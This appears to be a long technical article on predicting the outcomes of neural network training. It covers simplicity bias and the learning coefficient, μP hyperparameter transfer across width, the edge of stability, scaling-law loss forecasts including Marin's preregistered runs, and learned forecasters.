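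The theory measures complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For a single weight w with excess loss w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With excess loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. As *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains, an ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Models such as neural networks can have a smaller λ, so they can be compressed further than their number of parameters suggests.

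Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use an approximate formula to compare two solutions. Each has a total cost of

nℓ + λ ln n

and the solution with the lower cost has the higher probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 5, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10.

| Examples | Cost of simple solution | Cost of accurate solution |
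|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 544.5 | 569.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,146.1 | 5,092.1 |

With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is more than ten billion times as probable, even though its loss is higher. The accurate solution becomes more probable at about 4,170 examples, where n/ln n equals 500, the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. This crossover is approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If the losses were equal, the solution with the lower λ would be more probable for any amount of data.

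A developer could thus specify the intended behaviour perfectly in the data and still get a simpler approximation to it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise this as a concern for AI alignment, although ranking goals by simplicity has its own problems.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. There is some evidence that SGD behaves similarly if training steps are treated as the counterpart of examples. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. When the training set contained an intermediate variety of relationships, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a general statistical method, and later specialised in the relationships they had been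 trained on. The general solution had a lower estimated λ but a higher loss than the specialised one. A forecast that the models would learn the simplest good solution would therefore have matched their behaviour midway through training but not at the end.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in small networks with quadratic activations. During training, estimates of λ tracked the start of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted the training data. According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), the link between λ and generalisation outside the Bayesian setting still rests on experiments. Because researchers estimate λ around a solution they already have, it can help them compare known candidates but doesn't tell them which solutions a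 new run might find.

### When the simplest function is the wrong one

Simplicity bias can make a network ignore useful information. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied only on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits between test images, accuracy fell to about chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference.

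Such a feature is called a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails elsewhere. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal it, because the shortcut works there too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions that appear to solve hard problems, and uses a small network to check for shortcuts. If the small network does well on a task that should be difficult, the dataset probably contains one. A forecaster can run this test with little compute before the main run and, after such a result, expect the large network to use the same shortcut.

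The bias also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks and found that each architecture has a characteristic level of complexity. This level is often low, largely because of components such as ReLU, but other activation functions can raise it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to find better activation functions for particular tasks. For images, it found functions very similar to the standard ones. For tabular data, some regression problems and tasks with shortcuts, it found functions that favoured more complex solutions and worked better. A forecaster therefore has to specify the architecture to predict that a network will learn a simple function, and consider whether the bias suits the task before predicting that the network will perform well.

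### No agreed measure of simplicity

Researchers have no agreed measure of a function's complexity. Besides Lempel-Ziv compression and λ, they use the length of the shortest Boolean formula and the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a differently classified point nearby. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several such measures correlate with one another and with a function's probability. They also found differences between the measures, and said it was an open question which one best captures real-world regularities.

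The measures give very different results for parity, the function that computes whether the number of ones in the input is even. Parity is simple by description length because a one-line program can compute it. By measures of sensitivity, it is about as complex as possible, since flipping any single input bit changes the answer. Sensitivity is the better guide here, because the ordinary networks that Abbe and Sandon trained failed to learn parity. That failure is consistent with the bound on P(f), which allows simple functions to be rare.

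Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore treat the choice of description language as part of the inductive bias. Predicting that a network will find the simplest fitting function means little until the forecaster specifies a measure of simplicity. If the forecaster can choose the measure after the run, almost any outcome can count as simple. A fair test would fix the measure in advance, rank several candidate functions that all fit the training data, and check the ranking against training runs with many different seeds.

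In small networks, a forecaster can avoid the problem by sampling functions and counting them, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did. This is impossible for a large language model, because random weights would practically never fit the training text and nobody can list the candidate functions. We can then use simplicity only for conditional forecasts, for example that a network will probably use an easy shortcut if the data contain one.

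## Choosing the settings of a large run from small runs

An engineer has to choose many settings before a run, including the spread of the network's initial weights, which can change which functions training finds. The learning rate is often the most important setting. If it is too low, the run wastes compute, and if it is too high, the loss diverges. With a small network, an engineer can try dozens of values and keep the best. Doing this for a run that lasts months would take too much compute, so laboratories tune a smaller model, called the proxy, and use the results to predict the best settings for the large one. This method, called hyperparameter transfer, often fails with ordinary networks unless the engineer also rescales the settings.

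### Why the best learning rate drifts

Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, at widths from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over this range. The widest network performed very badly or diverged at the learning rate that was best for the narrowest one.

The cause is the way a hidden unit adds up its inputs. In a layer of width n, each unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and sums the products. The weights are random at the start of training, so the products have mixed signs and largely cancel. The sum of n such products of size s is typically about √n · s. If the inputs are about 1 in size, initial weights of size 1/√n therefore give a sum of about 1 at any width. Most software sets up networks this way by default, and researchers call this setup the standard parametrisation.

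The changes that training makes to the weights mostly push the sum in one direction, because the gradient depends on the inputs, so they do not cancel in the same way. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, almost regardless of the gradient's size, so one step can change the sum by about nη. With η = 0.001, this is about 0.26 at width 256, a moderate change to a sum of about 1, but about 4.1 at width 4,096, which is about four times the sum itself.

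Dividing the learning rate by 16 in every layer would fix the hidden layers but slow down others. The embedding layer, which converts each token into a vector, looks up a row of numbers instead of summing over the width, so its output changes by about η per step at any width. With the lower rate, it would learn 16 times more slowly.

### The maximal update parametrisation

Yang and Hu had earlier developed the maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of rules for SGD that treats each kind of layer separately. Yang and colleagues extended it to Adam. The rules follow from requiring that each layer's update change its outputs by an amount that does not depend on width and is as large as possible without causing divergence.

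- **Input weights.** Each output of an embedding layer is a single weight, and other input layers sum over a number of inputs that does not grow with the network. Neither the initial weights nor the learning rate should depend on n.
- **Hidden weights.** The initial weights are random, so their variance should be 1/n, as in the standard parametrisation. The effects of the updates add up over n inputs, so the learning rate should also fall as 1/n.
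- **Output weights.** These also sum over n units, and training aligns the weights with the activity of those units. Multiplying the sum by 1/n keeps it from growing with width. With this multiplier in place, the initial variance and the learning rate can stay constant.

| Weights | Initial variance | Output multiplier | Learning rate under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and all biases | constant | 1 | constant |
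| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output weights | constant | 1/n | constant |

For transformers, μP also changes how attention is scaled. An attention layer computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying two vectors of length d entry by entry and summing the products. Standard transformers divide the sum by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors. Training makes the vectors correlated, so μP divides by d instead.

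The rules specify how settings change with width and leave their actual values to the engineer. Suppose a sweep at width 256 finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best for all layers. Transferring it to width 4,096 gives these settings:

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden-layer learning rate | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Output-layer learning rate | 0.004 | 0.004 |
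| Typical size of initial hidden weights | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Output multiplier, relative to width 256 | 1 | 1/16 |

When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the hidden-layer learning rate falls sixteenfold, from 0.004 to 0.00025. One step can still change a hidden unit's sum by about 1, because 256 × 0.004 and 4,096 × 0.00025 are equal.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved an exact version of this rule in *μpscaling Small Models*. They enlarge a network by copying every hidden unit k times and dividing the weights that read from the copies by k, so the enlarged network computes the same function. The two networks stay equivalent during training only if each divided weight changes by 1/k as much as the original weight. Under Adam, this means dividing the hidden-layer learning rate by k, so 16 copies again require a sixteenfold reduction. Adam's small stabilising constant and the weight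 decay also need rescaling. The enlarged network learns nothing extra while its copies stay identical, so Ma and colleagues add a little noise to separate them and use the resulting network as the starting point for training a larger model.

Initial weights and learning rates also determine whether a very wide network learns features or stays in the lazy regime, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Yang and colleagues argue that μP is the only scheme of this type that supports transfer across width in general. Under the others, as the network widens, either some quantity grows without bound or some layers stop learning, so their learning rates no longer matter.

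### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues first demonstrated the method at large scale on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Their proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. They trained it 467 times with randomly chosen settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. These runs used about 3.3 trillion tokens in total, 11 times the 300 billion in the main run. But each token took 168 times less compute, so the whole search used just under 7% of the main run's compute. The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights affected the results most.

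The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings. Some of this difference may come from two other differences between the models. By mistake, they encoded the positions of tokens differently. The model with transferred settings also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so Yang and colleagues trained it in 32-bit, while the other used 16-bit. On most benchmarks, the model with transferred settings performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

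A smaller experiment on machine translation is better controlled. For the same compute, Yang and colleagues could try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly and 35.33 when they transferred settings from the small one. When they copied settings from the small model without using μP, training diverged.

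### The procedure

A transfer has five steps:

1. **Choose the proxy.** It should use the same data, optimiser and type of architecture as the large run. For transformers, Yang and colleagues found that transfer generally worked from a width of about 256, with at least 4 layers, batches of 32 sequences, 128 tokens per sequence and 5,000 steps.
2. **Check the code.** Train networks of several widths for a few steps and record the typical size of the activity in each layer. If it grows or shrinks steadily with width, the code does not implement μP correctly.
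3. **Sweep.** Train the proxy with many combinations of settings and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. **Compare widths.** Repeat a narrower sweep at two or three widths, such as 256, 512 and 1,024, and check that the lowest points line up. A small shift is usually harmless because the loss changes little near its minimum, but a steady drift is a warning.
5. **Transfer.** Rescale the settings according to the rules and train the large model once.

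Under μP, the random output at the start of training vanishes as the network widens, but it can still be noticeable in a narrow proxy and make the proxy a worse match for the large model. Setting the output weights to zero at the start removes this difference, and Yang and colleagues found no harm from doing so. They also recommend giving the vectors in each attention head at least about 32 dimensions, even in a narrow proxy, because the results of the sweep otherwise become noisy.

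Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) used a variant of μP for *Toto 2.0*, a family of models from the software company Datadog that forecast time series such as server load. Their proxy had 10 million parameters and a width of 256, and each trial took a few hours. A full search would have covered about 10¹⁹ combinations, so they tuned the settings in four rounds, starting with the architecture and ending with the schedule for lowering the learning rate. They then used the same configuration for five models ranging from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and the forecasts improved with each increase in size. Good transfer should produce steady improvement, but only a sweep at 2.5 billion parameters could show how close the settings were to the best ones for the largest model.

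Settings can also be transferred from a large model to a small one. Yang and colleagues describe a 6-billion-parameter model whose training repeatedly became unstable. They rescaled its settings for a 100-million-parameter model, which also became unstable. They then solved the problem by searching for new settings on the small model. Before a large run, an engineer can use the same test to check, with little compute, whether the planned settings are likely to fail.

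### Depth, batch size and training length

The derivation of μP covers only width. Yang and colleagues found that most settings also transferred across depth in transformers that normalise activity before each block, but the best spread of initial weights did not. When normalisation came after each block, transfer across depth was unreliable.

The reasoning behind the width rules also suggests a rule for depth. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. If an update shifts the outputs of all L blocks in a similar direction, the total changes in proportion to L, just as the sum in a hidden unit changes in proportion to n. Dey and colleagues (2025) therefore scale each block's output by 1/L and adjust other settings.

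For batch size, the older rules disagree. One raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and another in proportion to its square root. Yang and colleagues cite a later study that found no consistent relationship across datasets and models. They also cite a formula by McCandlish and colleagues that may reconcile some of these findings:

best learning rate = a / (1 + b/B)

B is the batch size, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and task. If b is 1,000, doubling the batch from 100 to 200 raises the best learning rate by 83%, which is nearly proportional, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the rate by only about 5%. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which the best learning rate was roughly stable above a certain batch size. A proxy with a very small batch could therefore give a misleadingly low rate.

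Training length is harder to handle, because μP assumes a fixed number of steps as the network widens, but developers often increase the data in proportion to the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, a network four times as wide has about 16 times as many parameters, so it would then train for about 16 times as many steps at the same batch size.

This particularly affects weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction ηλ at every step, where λ is the decay setting. If ηλ is 0.0001, decay alone would reduce a weight to about 37% of its initial value over 10,000 steps, and to almost nothing over 160,000. To keep the total shrinkage the same, ηλ would have to fall as 1/n². Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tried this and found that the best learning rate drifted less. But the shape of the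 loss curve around the best rate still changed with width, and they regard the right rule as an open question. Yang and colleagues expect the same difficulty for any setting whose main purpose is to prevent overfitting, since the right amount depends on both the amount of data and the size of the model.

Engineers can also fit a formula to the best settings at several small scales and extrapolate it. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.002 for one with 1 billion. A power law through these points predicts 0.001 for 10 billion. Such laws can also include training length, and researchers have fitted similar ones for batch size and weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that fitting these laws requires many sweeps and that they may fail outside the range of the fit. For example, a law fitted at a fixed number of tokens per parameter may not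 apply to a model trained on far more data. The two methods work well together, with μP used for width and fitted laws for the settings μP does not cover.

### Measuring the quality of a transfer

A best learning rate that stays constant across widths does not by itself show that μP is better than a fitted law, because dividing out the fitted law also leaves a roughly constant value. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore compare methods by three measures: how well a simple formula fits the loss at different widths and learning rates, how much a misjudged learning rate raises the loss as the network widens, and how much worse the final loss is than with the best known method.

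The second measure comes from a short calculation. Suppose that with the best learning rate, the loss approaches its infinite-width value as n^(−α). Suppose also that the logarithm of the best rate approaches its own limit as n^(−β), and that the curvature of the loss around the best rate changes as n^γ. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola, so the cost of a misjudged rate is half the curvature times the square of the error, which scales as n^(γ − 2β). Relative to the improvement still available from extra width, the cost scales as n^κ, where

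κ = α − 2β + γ

If κ is negative, errors matter less as the network gets wider. For example, with α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0, κ is −0.5, and making the network 16 times as wide cuts the relative effect of an error to a quarter.

Kalra and Barkeshli applied these measures to GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048, trained for 10,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. μP had a κ of −2.64. The standard parametrisation also had a strongly negative κ and a similar final loss, but its loss curves were noisier because training was often unstable near the best learning rate. The fitted formula's error was about three times as large with the standard parametrisation as with μP. In their experiments, μP helped mainly by making the results of small runs easier to extrapolate.

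### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli's version of the standard parametrisation already divides the learning rate by the width in every layer. It differs from μP in the learning rates of the embedding and normalisation layers, the initial output weights and the scaling of attention. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these four differences.

Changing the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to match μP on all three measures. Making this rate fall as 1/n in μP brought the instability back. Changing the initial output weights made almost no difference. Changing the attention scaling alone, in either parametrisation, made κ strongly positive, so adopting only some of μP's rules can make transfer worse.

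Slowing down the embedding layer early in a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, and the increase was smaller when the change came later. Speeding up this layer early in a standard run removed the instability. It is surprising that a layer that learns too slowly can make training unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli do not fully explain why.

With AdamW, most of the benefit of μP may come from dividing the learning rate by the width everywhere except in the embedding layer. The evidence comes from models of up to about a billion parameters, with one dataset, a fixed depth and a single random seed per configuration. Checking this rule at several widths would be sensible before relying on it for a much larger run.

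### Why a small model can be enough

Transfer depends on the best learning rate settling at a much smaller width than the loss does, which Yang and colleagues could not explain. The proxy has to be wide enough that its best learning rate has almost stopped changing, but its loss must still be well above that of a wider model, or there would be no reason to train the large one.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, call transfer fast if the extra loss from using the proxy's settings shrinks faster than the loss gap between the finite and infinitely wide networks. If the curvature does not change with width, this means β > α/2, or a negative κ. They prove that, with a large enough compute budget, tuning a small model beats tuning the final model directly if and only if transfer is fast.

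μP alone does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti trained two-layer networks to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, which is hard for narrow networks of this type. The best learning rate kept drifting with width, and the cost of transferring it fell no faster than the loss gap. In another artificial task, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. Sweeps at two or three small widths would have lined up and still given the wrong answer for wider networks.

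The best learning rate transferred across widths much better in language models trained with Adam. In a four-layer transformer, it was essentially the same at width 2,048 as at width 128, although the loss kept falling as width increased. To find out why, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti split each layer's update into directions and calculated how much each one lowered the loss. The 60 most important directions in each layer accounted for most of the total reduction, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions produced most of the benefit of extra width, but their contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. The best learning rate therefore depends mostly on the top 60 directions, so it changes little with width.

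With Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over many directions, the shared part was less dominant. The best learning rate changed more with width, and the best rate at width 128 was clearly too far from the best rate at large widths. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti describe their evidence as qualitative, but it suggests that an engineer who changes the optimiser should repeat the comparison across widths. Khwaja and colleagues, for example, trained most of *Toto 2.0*'s weights with a variant of Muon.

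### The edge of stability

The learning rate also controls how sharply the loss curves around the network's current weights. For one weight w with loss hw²/2, the curvature is h, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The one-weight network described at the beginning has a curvature of 8, so its learning rate has to stay below 2/8 = 0.25, and its loss rose at a rate of 0.3.

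In a real network, the curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when each step uses the gradient over the full dataset, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Training does not diverge. The weights oscillate in the steepest directions and the loss fluctuates from step to step, but it still falls over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature should settle near 200, and with 0.02, near 100.

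A forecaster can therefore use the learning rate to predict the curvature later in training, but cannot rely on the curvature at the start to set an upper limit on the learning rate. The 2/η threshold applies to plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and Adam and small batches change it. Developers also usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. Kalra and Barkeshli write that in language models this moves the network into regions where the curvature is low enough for the highest rate in the run. They think this is why the size of the initial output weights made little difference in their experiments.

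The oscillations make individual steps hard to predict, but their average effect is more regular. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described the central flow, a smooth path that predicts the trajectory of the weights with the oscillations averaged out. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti similarly took a moving average of the weights during training. Along this averaged path, they added up the changes in loss that the gradient predicted for each small change in the weights, and the total almost exactly matched the actual fall in the loss.

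## Predicting the loss of a large run

If the settings are well chosen at every size, the losses of successively larger runs lie on a smooth curve, which a forecaster can extend to predict the loss of a run that hasn't started. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that the loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. In practice the line bends, because some of the loss remains however large the model gets.

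### From small runs to a forecast

Training a transformer takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to compute the output and about four more to compute the gradient. One model in Marin's Delphi suite has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7.0 billion tokens. The formula gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the model's nominal budget of 3 × 10²⁰.

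For a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so there is a best size in between. The usual procedure finds that size at several small budgets and extrapolates:

1. Choose a ladder of compute budgets, for example from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations.
2. At each budget, train models of several sizes, each on D = C/6N tokens.
3. Fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of N, and take its lowest point as the best loss for that budget.
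4. Leave out the largest budgets and fit L = E + A·C^(−α) to the rest. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable.
5. Check the formula against the budgets left out.
6. Refit with all the runs, extrapolate to the planned run, and state an error that allows for the misses in step 5 and for the greater distance.

Suppose that models with 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 billion parameters, each trained with 10²⁰ operations, reach losses of 2.52, 2.50 and 2.54. The parabola through these points is lowest at about 0.7 billion parameters, where the loss rounds to 2.50. Suppose also that the same procedure gives a lowest loss of 2.26 at 10²¹ operations, and that the planned run will use 3 × 10²³.

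If the floor is 1.7, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above it by 0.7, from 0.80 to 0.56. The planned run uses 300 times the compute of the larger budget, which is 2.48 tenfold increases. The part above the floor should shrink to 0.56 × 0.7^2.48 = 0.23, so the forecast loss is 1.93. With a floor of 1.8, the same two measurements give 1.96.

| Assumed floor E | α | Loss at 10¹⁹ | Loss at 10²² | Forecast at 3 × 10²³ |
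|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 2.77 | 2.04 | 1.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.119 | 2.82 | 2.08 | 1.89 |
| 1.7 | 0.155 | 2.84 | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| 1.8 | 0.182 | 2.87 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

All four curves pass exactly through both measurements, since two points can't determine three constants. More runs help, but the curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.8 differ by only about 0.01 at 10²², so a test run there could land within 0.01 of the forecast without showing which floor is right. At 3 × 10²³ they differ by 0.03.

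### Kaplan and Hoffmann

Estimates of the best model size for a given compute budget have changed. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that model size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the Kaplan rule gives a model about 155 times larger, and the Hoffmann rule gives one about 32 times larger.

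Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues on the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, so the rate had not come down by the end of the shorter runs. In 2024 Porian and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan result and found three other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left the last layer out of their compute count, warmed up the learning rate for too long in small models, and not retuned the optimiser for each size. Correcting these brought the result into line with Hoffmann's, even without careful learning rate decay.

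These errors mattered most in the small models, and the extrapolation then carried them to the large ones. Delphi's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and each model has one table that converts tokens to vectors and another, the last layer, that converts vectors back to tokens. The two tables hold about 13% of the parameters in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but they would hold about 80% in a model of the same design with a width of 512 and eight layers. Leaving out either table would therefore badly distort the count for the smaller model.

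Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Their estimate of E was 1.69. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of the data points from a figure in the paper, refitted the formula and got 1.82. Both estimates were based on largely the same runs. The uncertainty about the floor in the invented example is therefore about as large as it was for the best-known scaling law.

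The formula also holds only over a limited range. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data goes to zero, although an untrained model has a finite loss. For a fixed amount of data, it predicts that a larger model always has a lower loss, but a large enough model can overfit and get worse when it trains on the same data many times.

### Marin's public forecasts

The most informative tests are forecasts published in advance, and Marin has made several. Li and Liu report that its Delphi suite has 88 runs with a common recipe. Of these, 81 had budgets between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Marin held out seven larger runs: three seeds at 10²¹, three at 10²², and a single run at 10²³ with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. Marin reports that its forecast for the 10²³ run was within 0.2% of the final loss.

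The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for any one token, and its training used about 10²³ operations. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the preregistered loss as 2.252. The final loss was lower by less than 1%, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), so it must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. Snowball, a later run with 67 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, also came within 1% of its target.

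Forecasts look more accurate than they are when their errors are given as percentages of the loss, because most of the loss is a floor that more compute can't remove. Converting the errors into compute is more informative. In the invented example with a floor of 1.7, lowering a loss of 2.26 by 0.2% takes about 5% more compute, and lowering it by 1% takes about 30% more. Delphi's forecast is impressive by this standard. A forecast that is accurate to within 1% is good enough to detect that a run has gone badly wrong, but an error of that size could hide a modest improvement or a modest mistake.

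For its run with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, Marin trained a ladder of four smaller models and published a forecast for the loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts from many sources. Open Athena, the non-profit organisation that employs Marin's engineers, reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. It called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team meant to keep improving the model during the run. This makes the forecast a weaker test than Delphi's, because a loss below it could mean either that the improvements worked or that the scaling law was too pessimistic.

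Li and Liu froze their forecast for this run on 25 August 2026, then scored it against the next 14 measurements, up to 14.61% of training. Its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own law. Without the five early measurements from the run, their method's error would have been 0.079, worse than Marin's, so its advantage came from using those measurements.

All 14 measurements fell inside the 90% interval, but successive points on one curve are far from 14 independent tests. The forecast for the end of the run was 2.031, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The loss had already reached 2.2525 at 14.61% of training, so the run could end in the top third of that interval only if the loss rose again. Both forecasts also assume a loss floor of 1.5, so an error in that value would affect both.

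The run finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). During training, Marin changed the data mix and lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Comparing the final loss with the August forecasts therefore tests the scaling law and the effect of these changes together.

Marin's record is also partly due to its choice of designs. Dial, who led the model's design, wanted an architecture the team could trust to scale predictably. The two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had provided evidence of stability that would not have applied to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger advantage to be worth adopting. A laboratory that adopts riskier designs should expect larger forecast errors, even if it uses the same forecasting method.

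### Forecasters that learn from past runs

A scaling law reduces each run to one or two numbers, but a laboratory's records contain much more, including the optimiser, the data recipe, the batch size and the shape of the loss curve so far. Several groups have tried training neural networks to predict loss from this additional information.

Li and Liu used TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. It reads a table of past runs' settings and losses and predicts a new run's loss without updating its weights. They compared it with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and with NCPL, a language model that Zhang, Wen and Ma fine-tuned to predict a run's loss from its settings, written as text. The table shows the average error in final loss for models larger than any in the past runs.

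| Collection of runs | What varies besides size and data | Formula | NCPL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Optimiser and its settings | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| StepLaw | Learning rate and batch size | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Marin mixture-of-experts | Number of experts, routing | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| DataDecide | Data recipe, 25 kinds | 0.110 | 0.125 | 0.018 |

In the Marin and StepLaw collections, the learned forecasters are only slightly better than a formula from 2022. The gains are large in the last two rows, but there TabPFN was given the data recipe, which neither NCPL nor the formula can take as an input. When Li and Liu withheld the recipe from TabPFN, its error on DataDecide rose from 0.018 to 0.112, about the same as the formula's. Every recipe in the test also appeared among the smaller runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well TabPFN would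 predict the loss for an untried recipe.

TabPFN also depended on a scaling law, since it predicted only the deviation from one. Using the law cut its average error on Delphi's seven large runs from 0.053 to 0.009, half that of an earlier forecast by the Delphi team. But TabPFN still missed by 0.032 on the largest run, which matters most. The margin that Marin reported was 0.2%, or only about 0.005 on a loss of about 2.3.

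NCPL's accuracy depends on the order in which a run's settings are listed, even though that order has no effect on the run. When Li and Liu changed the order, NCPL's average error grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.

General-purpose language models can also forecast the rest of a run from its description, code and first 20%. Zhao and colleagues compared 11 of them with eight other methods, using the skill score in which 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, and LC-PFN, a curve fitter given only the numbers, scored 0.62. The strongest models reached most of their skill when given only the first tenth of a run, and the description and code did not consistently help.

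The language models beat the curve fitters much more clearly at predicting rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts and the curves are noisy. The best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. About a third of that lead came from reading the description and code.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained models with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so no one could tell from the early curves which model would end up ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the changes and ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Picking the current leader was right 46% of the time. The two models can evidently predict something about how code changes affect training, although 36 pairs from a single sweep is a small sample.

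Adding records of similar runs to the prompt improved predictions of loss curves the most, cutting the error by 39%, while a code sandbox and literature search helped little. A model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on public training logs, matched the best general-purpose model on loss curves but not on rewards. This suggests that a laboratory may gain more from keeping careful records of its own runs than from using a more capable forecasting model.

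All the methods did poorly on sparsely logged runs from the public, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31. None could reliably predict which runs would fail.

### Rescaled curves as an alarm

Comparing the shape of a run's loss curve with those of smaller runs can give a more specific warning. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu and colleagues took the loss curves of models of different sizes, each trained at the best balance of size and data. They divided the compute at each point by the run's total, subtracted the floor from the loss, and divided what was left by its final value. The rescaled curves coincided.

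The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues explains most of this. At the best balance of size and data, moving a little compute from one to the other makes no difference, which requires a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. The size term is therefore always b/a times the data term, at any budget. After a fraction x of the tokens, the size term is the same as at the end, and the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−b). The rescaled loss is then

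(L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E) = (b/a + x^(−b)) / (b/a + 1)

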